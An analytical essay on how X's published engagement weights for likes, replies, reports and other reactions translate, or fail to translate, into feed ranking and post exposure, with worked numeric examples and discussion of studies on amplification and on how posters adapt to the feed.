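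However, a signal can appear in the code without affecting the order of the feed. In May, one of the reactions X's model predicted was "dwell", the time a user spends looking at a post. While X withheld the weights, outsiders couldn't rule out that dwell had a weight of zero and so added nothing to the score.

Showing that something is absent is harder. Narayanan noticed that the 2023 formula had no term for dwell and welcomed this, because rewarding dwell promotes trashy posts that people stare at but would never share. He could tell that the term was absent because Twitter had published every term of the formula. But a boost or labelling rule that is missing from the repository may be in the part that X held back.

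## What an engagement weight measures

Even if X's servers use the published weights, a reaction with a larger weight does not necessarily count for more in the ranking. Each weight is multiplied by a prediction, and predictions for different reactions differ greatly in size and in how much they vary from post to post.

### The published values

The table compares the revised 2023 weights with those that X published on 13 August 2026. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, lists the 2023 weights by parameter name. The 2026 weights come from Antipov and from a longer list in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). A dash means that the list has no separate weight for that reaction.

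| Reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet (now repost) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – |
| Quoting the post | – | 5 |
| Sharing by direct message | – | 5 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Clicking on a profile | 12 | 0 |
| Negative feedback in general | −74 | – |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 |
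| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

Likes and reposts kept their 2023 values, while replies lost almost two thirds of their weight. Some rows don't match exactly, because the 2023 parameter for profile clicks covered only clicks that Twitter classed as "good", and Twitter had one general term for negative feedback where X now has several.

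Reports disagree on whether a reply in 2023 was worth 27 likes or 27 retweets. The correct figure is 27 likes in Twitter's revised weights, which Narayanan's table for the Knight First Amendment Institute and *Engagement Weight Calculator* both use. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing took the figure of 27 retweets from Twitter's README, the file that explains the code, and valued a like at half a retweet. A reply would then be worth 54 likes, which was probably true of the weights Twitter first published.

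In the August code, a reply has a base weight of 5. X adds 15 to that weight if the viewer and the author follow each other and the item is an original post rather than a reply or repost. A 2% chance of a reply then adds 0.40 to the score instead of 0.10. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that a friend's post still gains very little if the viewer is unlikely to reply to it, so the extra weight isn't a general boost for friends.

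By early December X had also added labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note in the code that predicted replies don't count when the system ranks such posts. The public code lacks one of the switches that would enable this, so X may not have turned it on. If it has, the reply weight for those posts is effectively zero.

### One report and 468 likes

Soon after the release, people mistakenly claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. That figure is the August weight for a report, 234, divided by the weight for a like, 0.5. In the trade article *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Hutchinson (2026) made a milder version of the same mistake by repeating a Business Insider analysis that gave the weights as points per action, with about 20 points for a copied link and 5 for a reply.

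Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post, not the number of likes or reports it has. A post with 468 likes and one report will therefore score differently for different viewers, and the report doesn't subtract 234 from any of those scores.

X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct the misunderstanding. According to Antipov, they explained that a viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. With a small weight, the report term would hardly ever affect a score. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, exactly a thousand times less. The like term adds 0.025 and the report term subtracts 0.0117. On average, then, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

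The average is a poor guide to the few posts that people report. If a viewer has a 0.3% chance of reporting a post, the report term subtracts 0.702, which is more than the 0.5 that the like term would add if the viewer were certain to like it. Any report probability above about 0.21% outweighs a certain like. The figure of 468 is correct as an exchange rate between probabilities, since an extra 0.01 percentage points of report probability cancels 4.68 percentage points of like probability.

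Real reports can still affect a post indirectly, because the model learns from them. According to X's comments, as Antipov relays them, a reaction mainly changes what the system recommends to people who behave similarly, and a negative reaction affects ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. So if members of a group chat all open a link and report the post, their reports shouldn't have the same effect as reports from people who came across it while scrolling. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could nevertheless influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

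The correction for rarity affects how to read every weight, not just the one for reports. If each weight were the value X puts on a reaction, the score would be an expected value, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. One report would then be as bad, in X's judgement, as 468 likes are good. That isn't absurd, since a report may point to a threat or a fraud. But the weights would then need no correction for rarity, because the probabilities already reflect how rare each reaction is.

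But X describes its weights as reflecting both how much it values an action and how often the action happens, according to the paraphrase of its comment in *X published the real rules of reach*. The weight of 20 for copying a link might mean that X highly values copied links, or mostly that few people copy them.

X hasn't said how much of each weight is due to the correction. A full correction would make weights inversely proportional to frequency, so that two reactions of equal value contributed equally on average. A report would then need a weight of more than 500 in size to match a like. Its actual weight is only 234 in size, so if the correction were full, X would have to consider a like more important than a report, which is hard to believe. The correction is therefore probably partial, and outsiders can't remove it to find out what X values.

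*X published the real rules of reach* mentions the correction but largely ignores it. It calls copying a link the strongest positive signal "by far" and tells writers that all that matters is making posts people forward. To draw either conclusion from a weight of 20, one would also need to know how often people copy links and how much that varies from post to post.

### Weight, average contribution and effect on the order

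"How much does a reply count?" could be a question about any of these quantities:

- **The weight** is the number in X's file, such as 5 for a reply.
- **The average contribution** is the weight times the mean predicted probability. It shows how much of a typical score comes from that reaction.
- **The share of the variation in scores** is how much of the difference between posts' scores comes from that reaction.

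The order of a feed depends on differences between posts' scores, so a term's influence on ranking depends on its share of the variation in those scores. If a viewer were equally likely to like every candidate post, the like term would add the same amount to every score, and removing it would leave the order unchanged, however large its weight.

In the following invented example, four posts compete for one viewer's attention. The example uses the weights from August 2026 and omits the other reactions for simplicity.

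| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Like term | Reply term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 0.2% | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.065 |
| B | 9% | 0.6% | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| C | 9% | 1.4% | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.115 |
| D | 11% | 1.8% | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| **Average** | **10%** | **1%** | **0.050** | **0.050** | **0.100** |

Likes and replies contribute equally on average, because a reply has ten times the weight and a tenth of the probability. But the feed shows the posts in the order D, C, B, A, which is the order of the reply predictions. Post A comes last even though no other post is more likely to get a like.

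Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of variation. The reply term has a variance of 0.001 and the like term has a variance of 0.000025. The two terms are uncorrelated in this example, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores, and replies account for 97.6% of it. The chance of a like is always within 10% of its average, while the chance of a reply ranges from a fifth of its average to almost double it.

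For another viewer, the reverse could be true. Suppose the chances of a like are 2%, 6%, 14% and 18%, and the chances of a reply are 1.1%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 1.1%. The weights and average contributions are the same as before, but likes now account for 97.6% of the variance and decide the order. You can't tell from the weights alone whether likes or replies decide the order of a viewer's feed.

Only differences between posts in the same candidate pool affect their order. A user who likes nearly everything has a high like probability for every post, which raises all the scores together. Statistics on how reactions differ between users would therefore be of little help, even if X published them.

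The variance across a whole pool can also be misleading, because X displays only 35 of a few thousand candidates. Suppose a viewer has a 0.05% chance of copying the link to most posts but a 2% chance for a handful. With a weight of 20, the copied-link term adds 0.01 to most scores but 0.40 to the few exceptions, as much as an 80% chance of a like would add. A reaction like this could determine which posts reach the top even though it adds little to the typical score.

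The most direct way to measure the influence of replies is to delete the reply term, rank the same candidates again and count how many of the 35 displayed posts change. X could run this test on real feeds. Outsiders could try it with the miniature model that X has released, but that model's predictions may vary more or less from post to post than the full model's.

### Ratios, units and overlapping predictions

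If X doubled every weight, every score would double and the ranking would stay the same. A weight therefore has meaning only relative to other weights, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Between 2023 and August 2026, the weight on a report went from −369 to −234. That looks more lenient if the comparison is with a like, because the report weight fell from 738 times the size of the like weight to 468 times. Over the same period, it rose from about 27 times the size of the reply weight to about 47 times.

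Weights also depend on the units of the prediction. The August code has two terms for dwell. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the yes-or-no prediction of whether the user will dwell has a weight of zero. The prediction of how long the user will dwell has a weight of 0.004 per second. If X measured the time in minutes, a weight of 0.24 would produce the same ranking.

A small weight doesn't imply a small effect. Dwell time has the smallest nonzero weight on the August list, 0.004, but a predicted 25 seconds would add 0.1 to the score, as much as a 20% chance of a like. This calculation assumes that the published weight applies to seconds, though the model may convert its time predictions to another scale first.

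Probabilities can change scale too. Suppose X decided to count only replies of more than a few words, and this halved every predicted reply probability. Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 would then restore the same ranking. An outsider comparing the two files might conclude that X now valued replies twice as much, even though nothing in the feed had changed.

Correlated predictions cause a different problem. Posts that are more likely to be liked are usually more likely to be reposted too. In the extreme case, a viewer's chance of reposting is always a tenth of p, the chance of liking. The August weights then give 0.5p for the like and 0.1p for the repost, or 0.6p together. X could set the repost weight to zero and the like weight to 0.6, or the like weight to zero and the repost weight to 6, and every score would stay the same, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two reactions the ranking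 rewards.

Real predictions overlap only partly, but even that makes each term's share of the variation ambiguous. If two terms have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, each supplies a third of the total variance on its own. The last third comes from their correlation, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

Overlapping reactions can cancel out when their weights have opposite signs. Suppose a viewer is 1 percentage point more likely to reply to a quarrelsome post than to an otherwise identical calm one. This adds 0.05 to the quarrelsome post's score. If the viewer is also 0.02 percentage points more likely to report it, the post loses about 0.047 and keeps almost no advantage. A slightly higher chance of a mute would push it below the calm post.

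Even if most replies are disputes, a high reply weight means that X rewards argument only if the posts people argue under don't also attract too many predicted mutes, blocks and reports. The weights show how strongly each reaction would count, but only the predictions show how often the reactions occur together.

### How the weights changed between August and December

X has continued to adjust the weights since August. A user who follows each release recorded the weight for "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two changes each increased its magnitude by exactly 10%, and the last by almost exactly 5%. Such round steps look more like manual adjustments than recalculations from data on how often people use the button.

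Over the whole period, the weight grew by 29% while the weight on a like grew by 42%, so the increase doesn't show that X now punishes unwanted posts more severely.

| Reaction | August | Early December | "Not interested" relative to it, August | "Not interested" relative to it, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 86 times | 79 times |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
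| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 | 0.73 times | 0.95 times |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 | 0.18 times | 0.24 times |

From August to December, X's weights made "not interested" more important relative to copied links, mutes and reports, but less important relative to likes. Suppose a viewer has a 30% chance of liking one post and a 0.3% chance of marking it "not interested". For a second post, the chances are 10% and 0.05%. Counting only these two reactions, the August weights give the first post a score of 0.020 and the second 0.028, so the second ranks higher. The December weights give them 0.045 and 0.043, so the first ranks higher, even though the viewer is six times as likely to mark it "not interested" and X had increased the penalty for that reaction.

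Changes like these quickly make exact comparisons outdated. The claim that copying a link is worth 40 likes was wrong even in August, because it treated weights as points for actions. By December the ratio was also wrong, since 20 divided by 0.708 is about 28. A researcher who used the August weights to reconstruct November feeds would put some posts in the wrong order, even with perfect predictions of every user's reactions.

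Writers have kept citing the 2023 weights long after the system they came from was retired. PiunikaWeb (2026) presented a profile-click weight of 12 as part of the January 2026 release, and said that a reply the post's author answers was worth roughly 150 likes. Both figures come from the 2023 file, and the January release contained no weights. VentureBeat also noted that claims of a 75-fold boost for replies were circulating that month. When X published its new weights in August, profile clicks had a weight of zero and the list had no separate term for replies that the author answers.

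Broader statements about the weights have stayed more accurate. Reports had the largest weight of any reaction in both 2023 and 2026. A reply had a much larger weight than a like in both the 2023 and August files, although the ratio fell from 27 to 10.

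## From a post's score to the number of people who see it

The third step is that a higher score means more exposure. Within a single feed this is usually true, since raising one post's score while leaving the others alone can only move it up. But a score belongs to one post and one viewer, and a post's exposure depends on what happens in millions of separate feeds. To find a post's expected exposure, multiply its chances of getting through each stage for one user, then add up the results for all users:

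exposure = Σ over users of (r × f × k × s)

where, for each user,

- r is the probability that the post enters the candidate pool,
- f is the probability that it then passes the filters,
- k is the probability that it then ranks among the posts on display,
- s is the probability that the user then scrolls far enough to see it.

The engagement weights directly affect only k. They also have some indirect effect on s, because people are more likely to reach the third post in a feed than the thirtieth.

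The table follows an invented post by an author with 10,000 followers, on a network with a million other users.

| | Followers | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| r (retrieval) | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| f (filters) | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| k (ranking) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| s (scrolling) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Expected viewers** | **294** | **48** |

The post enters 2,000 strangers' pools and passes the filters for 1,600 of them. Even if the weights put it first in every feed, at most those 1,600 strangers could see it. If retrieval found it for 2% of strangers instead of 0.2%, the number of strangers who saw it would rise from 48 to 480 without any change in its score.

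Retrieval doesn't use the engagement weights. In the code X released in May 2026, the search for posts from unfollowed accounts selects them by how close their embeddings are to the user's. A post the user would reply to can still be too far from the user's embedding to enter the pool, in which case the reply weight has no effect.

Some other conditions for retrieval depend on what has already happened to a post. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code as of early December, reports that a post's first and 32nd likes each give it another way to reach strangers. These are actual likes, not the predicted likes in the formula. Mick also finds that the feed excludes replies and reposts from accounts a user doesn't follow, so r is zero for them. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, reports that X hasn't published its live retrieval server, so outsiders can't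 estimate r for a real post.

### The same score in different feeds

Suppose a post's score for each of three users doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. If the feed displays 35 posts, the post appears for a user only if it scores higher than that user's 35th-best other candidate.

| User | Best competing score | 35th-best competing score | Place at 0.10 | Place at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.25 | Not shown | Not shown |
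| Ben | 0.18 | 0.11 | Not shown | First |
| Chloe | 0.08 | 0.02 | First | First |

Ana might follow hundreds of busy accounts whose posts she often reacts to, so a score of 0.20 is still too low for the post to appear in her feed. The posts competing for Ben's feed have lower scores, so the same change moves the post from unseen to the top. Chloe would have seen the post first even without the change.

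With many users, the effect of doubling a post's score depends on how their cutoffs are distributed. If F(x) is the share of users whose cutoff lies below x, doubling a score of x raises the share of feeds that include the post from F(x) to F(2x). Suppose the cutoffs are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.45. A post with a score of 0.10 appears in 12.5% of feeds, and doubling its score triples that to 37.5%. Doubling a score of 0.30 raises the share from 62.5% to 100%, a factor of 1.6.

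Changing a weight also changes the scores of competing posts, so a post's score can rise while its position gets worse. Raising the reply weight from 5 to 10 adds 0.10 to the score of a post with a 2% chance of a reply. If the posts just below it have a 3% chance, they gain 0.15 and may overtake it. A feed also has a limited number of slots, so unless people start to read more of it, any exposure that one kind of post gains is taken from others.

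### The boost for paying subscribers

In 2023, Twitter boosted subscribers' tweets by multiplying their scores by two to four. Subscribers' reach might have risen by less than a factor of two or by more than a factor of four, depending on the user and the tweet. In his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan called it "completely incorrect" to conclude from the boost that subscribers reached two to four times as many users.

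The evenly spread cutoffs above produce both results. Multiplying a score of 0.10 by four raises the share of feeds from 12.5% to 87.5%, a factor of seven. For a post that starts at 0.30, the same boost raises the share only 1.6 times, because the share can't exceed 100%. The boost's effect also depends on which other tweets get it. If every competing tweet came from a subscriber and got the same multiplier, the order wouldn't change.

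Narayanan's own reason was the feedback between users and the algorithm. A boosted tweet gets reactions it wouldn't otherwise have had, and these affect who sees it next.

Outsiders can compare the ranked feed with the chronological one, but that doesn't isolate the effect of the boost. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) makes this comparison to see which kinds of accounts the ranking favours. It reuses the feeds that Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected in February 2023, about a month before the code release, so the algorithm was probably very similar to the published one. If subscribers were more visible in the ranked feed, the reason could be the boost, the weights or the different pool of posts.

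### What X does after adding up the score

As of August 2026, X adjusted the weighted sum in five ways before choosing which posts to show. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* sets them out in order.

The first step applies to posts whose negative terms outweigh their positive ones. X compresses their scores into a tiny band just above zero, which puts them below the other posts but keeps them in order among themselves. Without this step, the discounts that follow would raise these posts' scores, because multiplying −0.40 by 0.75 gives −0.30. Compression also limits the effect of a larger negative weight. If a post's score is already below zero, changing the report weight from −234 to −400 could only change its position among the posts at the bottom of the list.

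X next raises the scores of some posts that few people have seen. In August, a post qualified if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and X had shown it fewer than 1,000 times. Antipov adds that the post had to be less than 24 hours old, and that some of the settings vary between experimental groups. X can raise one such post towards the score found around slots 15 and 16 of the feed. This can easily affect the post's score more than a change in a weight would, because the new score comes from the posts around those slots and not from the post's own predicted reactions. By December, according to Mick, X had raised the limit to 50,000 followers and tried these posts only on strangers who read the language they were written in.

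The third adjustment keeps one author from filling the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, and each further post gets a smaller multiplier:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵐ

where m is the number of the author's posts that come before it. The fourth adjustment multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. It also applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow, so only their original posts escape it. The two discounts combine as follows.

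| Post by the same author | Original post, followed account | Unfollowed account |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Lowest possible | 0.25 | 0.19 |

These discounts are large compared with most changes in a weight. If a post has no negative terms, doubling one weight can at most double its score, which isn't enough to offset the discount on an author's third post. Even X's cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 would leave a post scored entirely on predicted replies with 37% of its score, slightly more than an author's fourth post keeps. The cut would also lower the scores of competing posts, whereas the author discount affects only that author's posts. The 0.75 factor is easier to overcome, since a stranger's post needs a score only a third higher to match a followed account's original post.

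The last of the five adjustments adds variety. X uses a determinantal point process, which chooses items that are individually good but not too alike. In its standard form, the value of a pair of posts is proportional to 1 − s², where s is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Two posts with a similarity of 0.9 therefore count for 19% as much as two equally good but unrelated ones. X applies its version to roughly the top 150 posts and sets the balance between score and variety at 0.65, where 1 would mean only score mattered. A post can therefore score above the cutoff and still lose its slot to a lower-scoring post on another subject.

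Accounts of the variety step differ slightly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that X re-sorts the chosen posts by their original scores, so variety affects which posts appear but not their order. Antipov describes the step as rearranging posts so that adjacent ones are less alike. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called the step experimental when it was added to the code in May.

After the ranking, the visibility system decides whether to allow each post, cover it with a warning or drop it. A post that X drops gets no exposure from that feed whatever its score, so this decision can outweigh any change in a weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 visibility checks that X skips when the viewer follows the author. One of them uses a spam classifier that X tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if it also flags some harmless posts. If it flagged the invented post from the first table,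 the 294 followers would still see it but the 48 strangers would not.

Advertising has a smaller effect. X separates the ranked posts by whether they are suitable to appear next to an ad, and may reorder them so that ads have suitable neighbours. It also puts suggested accounts in slot 6. Both can push a post further down the screen without removing it from the feed.

The cutoff is also lower for people who refresh often. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them if the user asks for a new feed in that time. Since it leaves out posts the user has already seen, a post that just missed the first feed may appear in the second with the same score.

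X has written other adjustments that it hasn't switched on. Mick reports that one would cut by 70% the scores of some posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, including posts with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls this pattern "negativity". Reposts have a positive weight in the formula, so if X turned the cut on, a post from one of these accounts could gain a little from a high predicted chance of a repost, then lose most of its score for having too many reposts relative to its likes.

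### How exposure responds to a change

Li and Gao simulated how changes to X's formula would affect exposure. They built a simplified version of the 2023 ranker, trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election, and compared the exposure of tweets linking to low- and high-credibility news sites. Changing the weights, for instance by halving the one for replies, did little to narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. The gap narrowed considerably when they changed the form of the formula so that likes and retweets counted in full only for tweets that the model also predicted would draw replies or quotes.

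However, the simulation assumes much of the third step. It gives a tweet with a median score about 101 exposures and scales the others in proportion, up to a limit of 50,000. Below that limit, doubling a tweet's score doubles its exposure. In Ben's feed, a small change moved a tweet from unseen to first place. This can't happen in the simulation, so it may underestimate the effect of new weights on individual tweets.

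Li and Gao checked their simulated exposure figures against the real impression counts of 18,884 tweets. Low-credibility tweets received similar shares of exposure in both, 22.1% in the simulation and 20.6% on the platform. But real exposure was much more concentrated, with the top tenth of tweets receiving 98.1% of it, compared with 82.5% in the simulation. Possible reasons include cutoffs and retweets that carry a popular tweet to new audiences. Treating exposure as proportional to score seems to work tolerably for broad groups of tweets but badly for the most successful ones.

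Another way to model concentration is to make exposure grow in stages. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated platform that first shows each new video to a random audience, for about 200 to 500 impressions. If more than 15% of these lead to engagement, the video enters the general pool. If it gets more than 100 interactions an hour, it joins a viral pool that serves the whole platform. With 300 initial impressions, the first cutoff is 45 reactions, so a video with 46 enters the general pool but one with 44 doesn't. Two extra reactions could therefore affect a video's exposure more than a large change in a ranking weight. These thresholds are settings in the simulator, not measurements of TikTok or X, so they only illustrate how such a system can behave.

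The same change in ranking can concentrate exposure on one platform and do almost nothing on another, depending on the platform's design. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compares a newest-first feed with a ranking called "Hot" on modelled versions of Reddit, Twitter, Facebook and TikTok. On Twitter, Hot made a post less likely to be reshared at all but had no clear effect on how many reshares the reshared posts got. On TikTok, it greatly increased the number of reshares per reshared post. On Reddit, it changed neither measure. The paper finds that reshares closely follow exposure, so these results also indicate how exposure changed.

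Better predictions can shift exposure even if the ranking's goals stay the same. In an experiment on Netflix, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that a better recommender moved viewing away from the most popular titles while increasing engagement overall. The gains held steady or grew as the experiment went on. Netflix has a catalogue of films and series, not a stream of users' posts, and the finding concerns what people watched rather than everything they were shown. Still, it suggests that an outsider who sees exposure change on a platform shouldn't assume that someone has changed the weights.

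### How today's feed trains tomorrow's

People's reactions to one feed become data for the next. Some of this happens within hours. In the code that X released in May, the ranking model uses up to 128 items from a user's engagement history, and retrieval depends on the same history. Someone who replies to three gardening posts at breakfast may have more gardening posts among the candidates by lunch, with higher predicted reply probabilities, even though the engagement weights haven't changed. Reactions also have a slower effect when X retrains its models on new records of who reacted to what.

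The same weights can therefore produce different feeds even for people with the same tastes. For example, two new users might each have a 2% chance of replying to any gardening or football post, while the model initially predicts 1% for both topics. The first user happens to reply to a gardening post and the second to a football post, and the model raises its prediction for that topic to 1.5% for each user. With a reply weight of 5, predicted replies now add 0.075 to the score of a post on that topic and 0.05 to the score of a post on the other. If everything else is equal, one feed fills up with gardening and the other with football, and further replies reinforce the difference.

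Some of the model's mistakes are also hard to detect. If it estimates a user's chance of replying to astronomy posts at 0.5% when the true figure is 3%, the reply term is 0.025 instead of 0.15. X may then never show the user an astronomy post, so it collects no reactions that could correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high gets corrected sooner, because X shows the posts and records that the user ignores them.

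*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) tested the fast part of the loop with automated accounts that simulated an interest in gaming, food or both. The number of matching videos in their feeds often rose steeply early on and stayed above both of the study's baselines. The effect was strongest for gaming, weaker for food and somewhat more moderate for accounts with both interests. People can get bored of a topic, unlike automated accounts, so their feeds might not narrow as much. The study also can't show how much of the change came from retrieval and how much from ranking, because a user's history can affect both.

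*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) builds the loop into a mathematical model. The model uses the previous month's retweets to estimate how strongly the algorithm favours each influential account for a given user. One parameter, α, controls how much similarity between users affects what they see. Another, β, controls how strongly the algorithm favours accounts that have already won the attention of similar users. The higher β is, the more last month's popularity determines this month's exposure. The paper assumes the loop exists rather than demonstrating it, but the model lets researchers study an intervention's effect on exposure separately from how people react once they have seen a post.

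The effect of a new weight therefore changes over time. If X raised the reply weight, it would at first show more of the posts its model already predicted people would reply to. People would reply to some of them, and the model might then predict more replies to similar posts, which would strengthen the original change. The effect could also fade if people grew tired of these posts and began muting their authors. Li and Gao don't retrain their ranker or update its users, so they estimate only the first stage, which they call the one-step effect.

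X's lift for little-seen posts partly counteracts the loop, because it collects reactions to posts that the ranking might otherwise never have shown. It does not help older posts, or posts from large accounts, that the model has scored too low.

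## How the supply of posts shapes the feed and responds to it

The fourth step is that a feed full of quarrels reflects the ranking and not merely a quarrelsome supply. Assume for now that the ranking has no influence on what people post. If quarrels make up a share s of the candidates, and the system selects each of them a times as readily as any other post, then

share of the feed = sa / (sa + 1 − s)

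Suppose a = 2. If 10% of the candidates are quarrels, they fill 18% of the feed. If 40% are quarrels, they fill 57% of the feed with the same weights. Someone who saw only the two feeds might conclude that they came from very different algorithms.

Equally, very different rankings can produce the same feed:

| Quarrels among the candidates | Selection factor a | Quarrels in the feed |
|---|---|---|
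| 25% | 4 | 57% |
| 40% | 2 | 57% |
| 57% | 1 | 57% |
| 73% | 0.5 | 57% |

An observer therefore can't tell from a feed's content alone whether the ranking favours quarrels, ignores them or works against them. Calculating a also requires the share of quarrels among the candidates, because a is the odds of a quarrel in the feed divided by the odds of one among the candidates.

The weights don't determine a either. Suppose a feed displays 35 of 2,000 candidates, and every quarrel outscores every post that isn't a quarrel. If the pool contains 10 quarrels, they fill 29% of the feed, and a is about 80. If it contains 20, they fill 57%, and a is about 130. With 35 or more, they fill the whole feed. The weights and predictions are the same each time, so a describes only how the ranking treated a particular pool.

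### What the baseline leaves out

Measuring amplification means comparing a feed with a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which influences count as supply. In an invented example, quarrels make up 30% of a user's ranked feed.

| Baseline | Quarrels in the baseline | Amplification | What can cause the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts on the platform | 5% | 6 | Whom the user follows, retrieval, ranking |
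| The user's inventory | 20% | 1.5 | Retrieval, ranking |
| The candidate pool | 25% | 1.2 | Ranking and the final filters |
| A chronological feed | 40% | 0.75 | Retrieval, ranking, time of day |

The chronological feed has the most quarrels because the user happened to open the app during a televised debate. All four figures are correct. The comparison with the chronological feed is the one a user needs when deciding which tab to open. Testing a claim about the engagement weights requires a comparison with the candidate pool, which only the platform can see. Even that comparison includes the effect of adjustments that X makes after adding up the score.

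Ratios of this kind also shrink as a type of post makes up more of the candidates. With a = 2, quarrels have an amplification of 1.8 when they make up 10% of the candidates and 1.4 when they make up 40%. A study of two countries could therefore find less amplification in the more quarrelsome one, even if the ranking treats quarrels the same way in both.

Researchers often choose a chronological baseline because it reflects whom the user follows, but Milli and colleagues point out that it doesn't reflect what the user wants from those accounts. Someone may follow a columnist mainly for the angry posts but have no way to ask for only those. If the ranking selects the angry posts, it may be giving the user what they would have chosen.

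Their survey of Twitter users, described earlier, helps separate these possibilities. The ranked feeds contained more hostility towards the other political side than the chronological ones, yet users didn't prefer the algorithm's political tweets. A third feed, which the researchers assembled from the tweets each user said they valued most, contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, but potentially more posts that agreed with the user's politics. So neither the choice of accounts nor users' stated wishes seem to explain all of the hostility in the ranked feeds, which supports the fourth step. Some of the extra hostility may still come from retrieval.

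*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Both groups used X during the same weeks, so a change in what people were posting can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that the choice of feed matters, but the experiment tested the whole algorithm, so it can't isolate the effect of the engagement weights.

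### The dispute over political YouTube

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips proposed that supply and demand could explain the growth of extreme political channels on YouTube, which many people had attributed to recommendations that led viewers down "rabbit holes" to ever more extreme channels. In their account, YouTube had made political videos cheap to produce and publish, and an audience for far-right videos already existed but had previously found few to watch. Extreme channels could therefore have grown even if the recommendations hadn't favoured them.

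Later studies gave this view some support. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, these studies found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. A viewer who arrives from another website has not followed a YouTube recommendation. Subscriptions are harder to interpret, because a recommendation may have introduced the viewer to the channel months earlier.

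Evidence about how viewers reach videos also can't show why the videos were made. If a channel's owner makes harsher videos in the hope of being recommended, the algorithm has influenced even the views that come from subscribers. Supply and ranking are then not rival explanations, because the ranking helped create the supply.

### How a constant ranking can change the supply

Suppose quarrels make up 10% of the candidate posts, a = 2, and posters notice which posts get seen. Each month, quarrels' share of the supply moves halfway towards their share of the feed.

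| Month | Quarrels in the supply | Quarrels in the feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 14% | 25% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 19% | 32% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 26% | 41% | 1.6 |

The share of quarrelsome posts in the feed more than doubles, although the weights have not changed. In this example, the ranking is responsible for the whole increase, because if it had treated all posts alike, with a = 1, quarrelsome posts would have stayed at 10% of the supply. An auditor would nevertheless attribute part of the increase to supply. An auditor who measured amplification every month would see it fall and might report that the ranking had improved.

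A/B tests tend to miss this effect for two reasons given in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022). Platforms can't easily divide posters into separate groups, because one person's posts may reach users in both versions of the feed. Posters also take time to adapt, and the test may end before they do. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues has a similar limitation, because both of its groups saw posts by people who had already had years to adapt to Twitter's ranking.

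### Models of strategic posters

How posters respond to the feed is hard to measure, so researchers have modelled it as a game between posters. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, where no poster could do better by changing only their own choice. The predictions depend heavily on what posters can choose and how much effort or money each choice takes.

In the model by Hron and colleagues, posters choose only what their content is about. To get as much exposure as possible, each poster picks a point in the space where the system represents users and posts. The better a post matches a user, the more likely the user is to see it. The temperature, τ, controls how sharply that likelihood rises. At τ = 0 the best match gets all the exposure, while a high τ spreads exposure over weaker matches, as a platform does when it explores by showing posts it is less sure of.

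Suppose half the users like only gardening and half like only football. Four posters each cover both topics, so their posts have a match of 0.71 with every user and each poster gets 25% of the exposure. If one poster switches entirely to gardening, that poster's match becomes 1 for the gardeners and 0 for the football fans. At τ = 0.1, the specialist gets 86% of the gardeners' exposure and almost none of the football fans', or 43% overall. At τ = 1, the specialist gets 31% of the gardeners' exposure and 14% of the football fans', or about 22% overall, so switching reduces the poster's exposure.

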